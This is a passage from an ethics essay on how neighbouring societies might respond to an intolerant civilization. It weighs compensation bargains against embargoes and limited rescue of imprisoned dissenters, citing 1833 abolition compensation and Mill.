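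A bargain can reward cruelty. When Parliament abolished slavery in most of the British Empire in 1833, it set aside £20 million to compensate the slave owners and gave nothing to the people they had enslaved. That may have been better than delaying abolition. But if the neighbours paid the citizens for each worker they released, the citizens could manufacture more workers to sell. It would be safer to pay once, in machines that can't suffer, after inspectors had confirmed that the factories were closed.

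A general refusal to trade is harsher, and should come after a fair offer has failed. It would hurt children and people who oppose the practice, and the citizens might drive their workers harder to replace what they used to import. An embargo on the parts needed to build more workers would do less damage and target the practice more directly.

### Rescuing dissenters

The intolerant civilization's prisoners can say what they want. This makes it easier to help them, but harder to excuse an invasion they have not asked for. Some might beg for an invasion, while others might love their city and be horrified to see foreign troops in it.

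Even if they all asked, a war would probably be disproportionate. The prisoners live in comfortable rooms, and a war might kill more people than the prisons hold. Any freedom it won would also be unlikely to last. Mill thought that people who owe their freedom to a foreign army seldom keep it, because they have not shown that they care enough to defend it. That is unfair to prisoners who gave up their careers to speak, but it is a reasonable worry about a society where most people sincerely believe the official doctrine. Once the troops left, the believers could bring back the censors and treat the dissenters as traitors.

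The neighbours can do a lot without going to war. They could take in anyone who escapes, smuggle in books, broadcast the prisoners' arguments, and offer better terms of trade if the government let its prisoners emigrate. They could also use a little force, for instance to protect a ship full of refugees from the patrol chasing it. If the government began killing its prisoners, the neighbours would have a case for a larger rescue, which they would have to judge by the same conditions as a war to free the workers.
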